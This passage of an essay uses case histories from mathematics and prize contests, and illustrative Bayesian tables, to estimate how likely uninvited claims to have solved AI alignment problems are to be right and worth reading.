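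Experts can reject many such papers without finding the exact mistake. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson advises readers to ignore the author's credentials and ask why the argument doesn't also apply to similar problems known to be easy. The blog post *debunking proofs* (2009) describes an argument, sent in by its author, that visiting every town exactly once is hard. Everything in it applied equally to travelling along every road exactly once. That problem has long had a quick solution, so the argument would have proved that an easy problem is hard.

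Fermat's Last Theorem attracted even more attempts. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1908 the Göttingen academy of sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof, funded by Paul Wolfskehl's will. F. Schlichting, who was answering the claimants in 1974, reported that the academy had registered 621 solutions in the first year but had never counted the total, and that by 1974 it had about three metres of correspondence (letter reproduced in Ribenboim, 1979, *13 Lectures on Fermat's Last Theorem*).

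According to the University of St Andrews' *27th June*, there were thousands of attempts to win the Wolfskehl Prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Only Andrew Wiles won it, in 1997, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded. Wiles was a professor at Princeton, and his success is weak evidence of the chances of the amateurs who sent in most of the manuscripts.

A fatal flaw in one version of a proof doesn't rule out a correct later version. In December 1993, Wiles told other mathematicians in *Fermat status* that reviewers had found several problems in his proof and that he had not yet settled one of them. He later completed the proof with help from his former student Richard Taylor. According to Singh in *The Wolfskehl Prize*, the academy then required two years of verification before it paid the prize.

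### When less obvious people succeed

In April 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. The journal, one of the most selective in mathematics, accepted the paper about five weeks later. Zhang had published very little and had once worked in a sandwich shop. He was an individual researcher but not an independent one, since he had a doctorate in mathematics and a university post.

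The referees could work quickly because Zhang had a precise theorem and built on a method that specialists knew well. In 2005, Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had shown that the method would give a result of this kind if someone could prove that primes are spread evenly enough among certain sequences of numbers. Zhang proved a weaker version of this that was still sufficient, so the referees knew which part was new and why earlier attempts had stopped there. Within about a year, other mathematicians had used further ideas to reduce Zhang's bound from 70 million to 246.

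Outsiders do much better when someone has chosen problems they could plausibly solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had published through InnoCentive, a company that invites anyone to submit solutions for a cash prize. The firms' own scientists had failed to solve most of them, in some cases after several years. Outsiders solved 49, or 29.5 per cent.

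The success rate per person was much lower. Of the 993 people who submitted solutions, 59 won (about 6 per cent). Each problem received 9.9 submissions on average, or roughly 1,640 in total, of which 75 won (about 4.6 per cent). A field can therefore have a good chance of solving a problem even when each claimed solution will probably fail.

People were somewhat more likely to win if they thought the problem was further from their own expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked them to rate this distance from 1 to 7, and each extra point raised the odds of winning by about 3.3 per cent. The effect is small and uncertain. The ratings came from 320 of the 993 people, and winners were over-represented among them. People with fewer scientific interests also did slightly better, so the successful outsiders were often specialists in something else.

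About 65 per cent of the people who answered the survey had doctorates. Winners spent about 112 hours on a solution, compared with 33 for the others, and nearly three-quarters of winners adapted existing solutions, their own or other people's. These results are a reason to listen to a trained physicist with an idea about a chemistry problem, but they give little reason to listen to someone who has just taken up science.

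The firms also told entrants exactly what would count as success. Jeppesen and Lakhani compare these contests with the prize of up to £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton thought only astronomy could provide the answer, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock. The rules specified how accurate the method had to be, so people could test the clock regardless of Newton's opinion.

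### How alignment differs

Alignment problems are less precisely stated than P versus NP, and many proposals depend on how future AI systems will behave. Mathematicians can eventually agree that the proof of a surprising theorem is right, but alignment researchers who agree that a proof is valid may still disagree about whether its assumptions hold or whether the conditions it meets were the right ones, as happened with Holtman's safety layer.

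The absence of an accepted solution is weaker evidence in alignment than in mathematics that every claimed solution was wrong. If an unknown mathematician had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1920, a careful reader could have recognised that the proof was right, whereas a sound proposal for aligning superhuman AI might not convince anyone until such systems exist.

There are reasons to expect claims about alignment problems to succeed more often than claims about the two mathematical problems. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, while people have worked on the formal shutdown problem for little more than a decade. Both mathematical problems are also famous because they are hard, so their success rates are too low to be a good guide to ordinary research questions. The measurable failures that Chen and colleagues studied are more like InnoCentive's problems, since anyone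 can train a model and score the result. For claims about those failures, a few per cent seems a more sensible starting estimate of the success rate than one in thousands.

Formal verification has become more valuable because AI models can now produce convincing mathematics faster than people can read it. In formal verification, someone translates a theorem and its proof into a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows. The result doesn't depend on the author's reputation or the quality of the writing. In 2026 a physicist working with Claude had a professional-looking paper after three days, then discovered a serious error near the start that undermined everything after it.

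AI reviewers are a poor substitute for this kind of checking. When researchers asked four models to review 200 published papers, one model recommended rejecting all of them and another mostly asked for minor changes. Most reviews also missed an error the researchers had inserted. By contrast, a system that tried to prove statistics papers' theorems in Lean found the errors that the papers' authors had later corrected, as well as smaller gaps and missing conditions.

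Lean checks only the theorem it is given. A verified version of Nayebi's theorem, for example, would not show whether anyone can learn its five rewards from data. Formal verification is most useful for narrow claims about a stated model, and it lets critics concentrate on the assumptions.

### Estimating the probability

Bayes' rule updates the starting odds that a claim is right by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. This ratio is the share of right claims that have the evidence divided by the share of wrong claims that have it.

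Suppose 1 in 1,000 claims to a full solution is right, and 90 per cent of right claims and 30 per cent of wrong ones address each of the problem's stated conditions. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment. The likelihood ratio is 90/30 = 3, so addressing every condition raises a claim's odds of being right from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of about 0.3 per cent.

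| Evidence, in the order found | Right claims | Wrong claims | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.1% |
| Addresses each stated condition | 90% | 30% | 3 | 0.3% |
| Answers the known counterexamples | 90% | 5% | 18 | 5% |
| A specialist finds no flaw in a day | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 34% |

The percentages in each row apply only to claims that passed the previous rows. Otherwise the calculation would count the same evidence twice, because authors who answer the known counterexamples usually address the stated conditions too. The second check has the largest effect because the ELK contest showed that a few counterexamples can defeat most proposals. If a claim addresses the conditions but leaves a known counterexample unanswered, its chance of being right falls to about 1 in 3,000.

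Good writing is weaker evidence that a claim is right than it used to be. If 90 per cent of right claims and 30 per cent of wrong ones are fluent and use mathematical notation correctly, the likelihood ratio is 3. If AI tools raise the share of wrong claims written this well to 80 per cent, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and good writing is almost no evidence that a claim is right.

The final probability depends heavily on the assumptions. In the next table, "strong evidence" means the three ratios above, which multiply to 513. "Weaker evidence" means ratios of 1.5, 5 and 4, which multiply to 30.

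| Starting probability of a full solution | After weaker evidence | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 34% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 5% |

Two careful readers could therefore give the same proposal a 3 per cent and an 84 per cent chance of being right. They would do better to compare their starting estimates and likelihood ratios than to argue about the final number. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 should remain doubtful even after a specialist has spent a day looking for a flaw without finding one, because on that estimate the wrong claims that pass such a search still outnumber the right ones by about 20 to 1.

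### The chance of a useful partial result

A wrong claim can still lead to a useful result. The only accepted paper on Woeginger's list came out of such a claim. In the 1980s, Ted Swart argued that P equals NP because a certain hard route-finding problem could be written as a reasonably small set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers can solve quickly. His attempt prompted Yannakakis to prove in 1988 that every set of the symmetrical kind Swart used must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, which ruled out the whole approach.

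The post *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015) describes the hope that such a proof, though surely wrong, may contain a trick for speeding up a practical calculation. The Wolfskehl fund also rewarded partial progress, paying Arthur Wieferich 100 marks for a proof, published in 1909, that any solution to one main case of Fermat's equation must satisfy a certain condition.

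Useful partial results are much more common than full solutions, so the starting estimate should be higher. Between 6 and 17 per cent of entries to the alignment contests won a main prize, but most uninvited claims are probably weaker than contest entries. Suppose 1 in 50 uninvited claims contains a useful partial result. The likelihood ratios should be smaller than before, because a proposal can be useful without addressing every condition or surviving every counterexample. With illustrative ratios of 2 if the proposal addresses the stated conditions, 5 if it deals with the known counterexamples, and 8 if a specialist finds something new in it, the probability rises from 2 per cent to 4, then 17, then 62.

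| Starting probability of a useful partial result | After weaker evidence (combined ratio 15) | After strong evidence (combined ratio 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 44% | 81% |
| 1 in 50 | 23% | 62% |
| 1 in 200 | 7% | 29% |

These estimates vary less than the ones for a full solution. A reader who asks only whether the problem has been solved will usually be right to answer no, but may overlook something useful. The reader can look for it by asking what would remain of the proposal if its largest claim were false. If a theorem or a new counterexample would remain, the author should probably publish that on its own.

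### Whether to read it

A claim is worth examining if the probability that it is right, multiplied by the value of finding out, exceeds the value of the time spent reading it. If a useful partial result would save other researchers 100 hours, a claim with a 2 per cent probability of being right has an expected value of 2 hours, which justifies an hour's reading but not an eight-hour day. If the reader finds in that hour that the author has dealt with the stated conditions and known counterexamples, the probability rises to 17 per cent and the expected value to 17 hours, which justifies a full day.

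Reading a new claim helps the field only if the reader would recognise a good idea that others would miss. A newcomer who can't tell whether a proof works adds little by reading it, and the tenth specialist to read a famous paper may add little too. Reading an obscure claim is more useful in this respect, because nobody else may be checking it.

A claim can be worth reading even if it is unlikely to be right. If a full solution would save researchers 10,000 hours, a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one is worth 10 hours of reading. But anyone can claim to have solved a valuable problem, and all claims to have solved the same problem are worth roughly the same if right, so their potential value doesn't help a reader choose among them. A reader with limited time gains most by starting with the claims that have the highest probability of being right per hour of reading.

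Computer scientists disagree about how much time to give claims about P versus NP. *debunking proofs* argues that refuting them isn't worth most experts' time, especially once the authors start to argue back. *in praise of pnp proofs* (2014) argues that looking at them is not a complete waste of time. The disagreement matters less if readers can reject most claims quickly and spend their time on the rest.

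Suppose readers receive 1,000 claims, one of which is right, and apply the three checks from the first table in order. The times are again illustrative.

| Check | Time per claim | Claims checked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address each stated condition? | 5 minutes | 1,000 | 83 hours |
| Does it answer the known counterexamples? | 1 hour | about 301 | 301 hours |
| Can a specialist find a new flaw? | 8 hours | about 16 | 126 hours |

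The three checks take about 510 hours, while having a specialist spend a full day on every claim would take 8,000. The right claim has a 77 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) of passing all three checks, compared with 95 per cent if the specialist reads everything. To justify the work, a full solution would have to be worth about 660 hours with the three checks and 8,400 without them. One or two wrong claims would probably pass too, so any claim that passes would need longer scrutiny.

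The Göttingen academy used a similar system. According to Schlichting, whom Ribenboim quotes, the secretary immediately returned manuscripts that were complete nonsense and passed anything that looked like mathematics to an assistant, who searched for mistakes. In the early twentieth century, the number theorist Edmund Landau used a printed reply with blanks for the page and line of the first error, which he asked students to fill in. This was quick and gave each author a specific objection to answer.

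The first check has to be fairly accurate as well as quick. If it rejected half of the right claims because they were badly written, the chance of finding the right claim in the example would fall from 77 to 43 per cent, however careful the later checks were. LessWrong's moderators can spare only a minute or so for many posts, so they have little choice but to judge the writing.

Authors can make the checks quicker. *debunking proofs* demands that any claimed proof that P doesn't equal NP begin by explaining how it gets around the known barriers, which are theorems showing that certain methods can't settle the question. An alignment proposal could begin with the known counterexamples and a short answer to each. If that cut the second check from an hour to ten minutes, readers in the example would save about 250 of their 510 hours. They would still have to check the answers, since a chatbot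 can write plausible ones for a proposal that fails.
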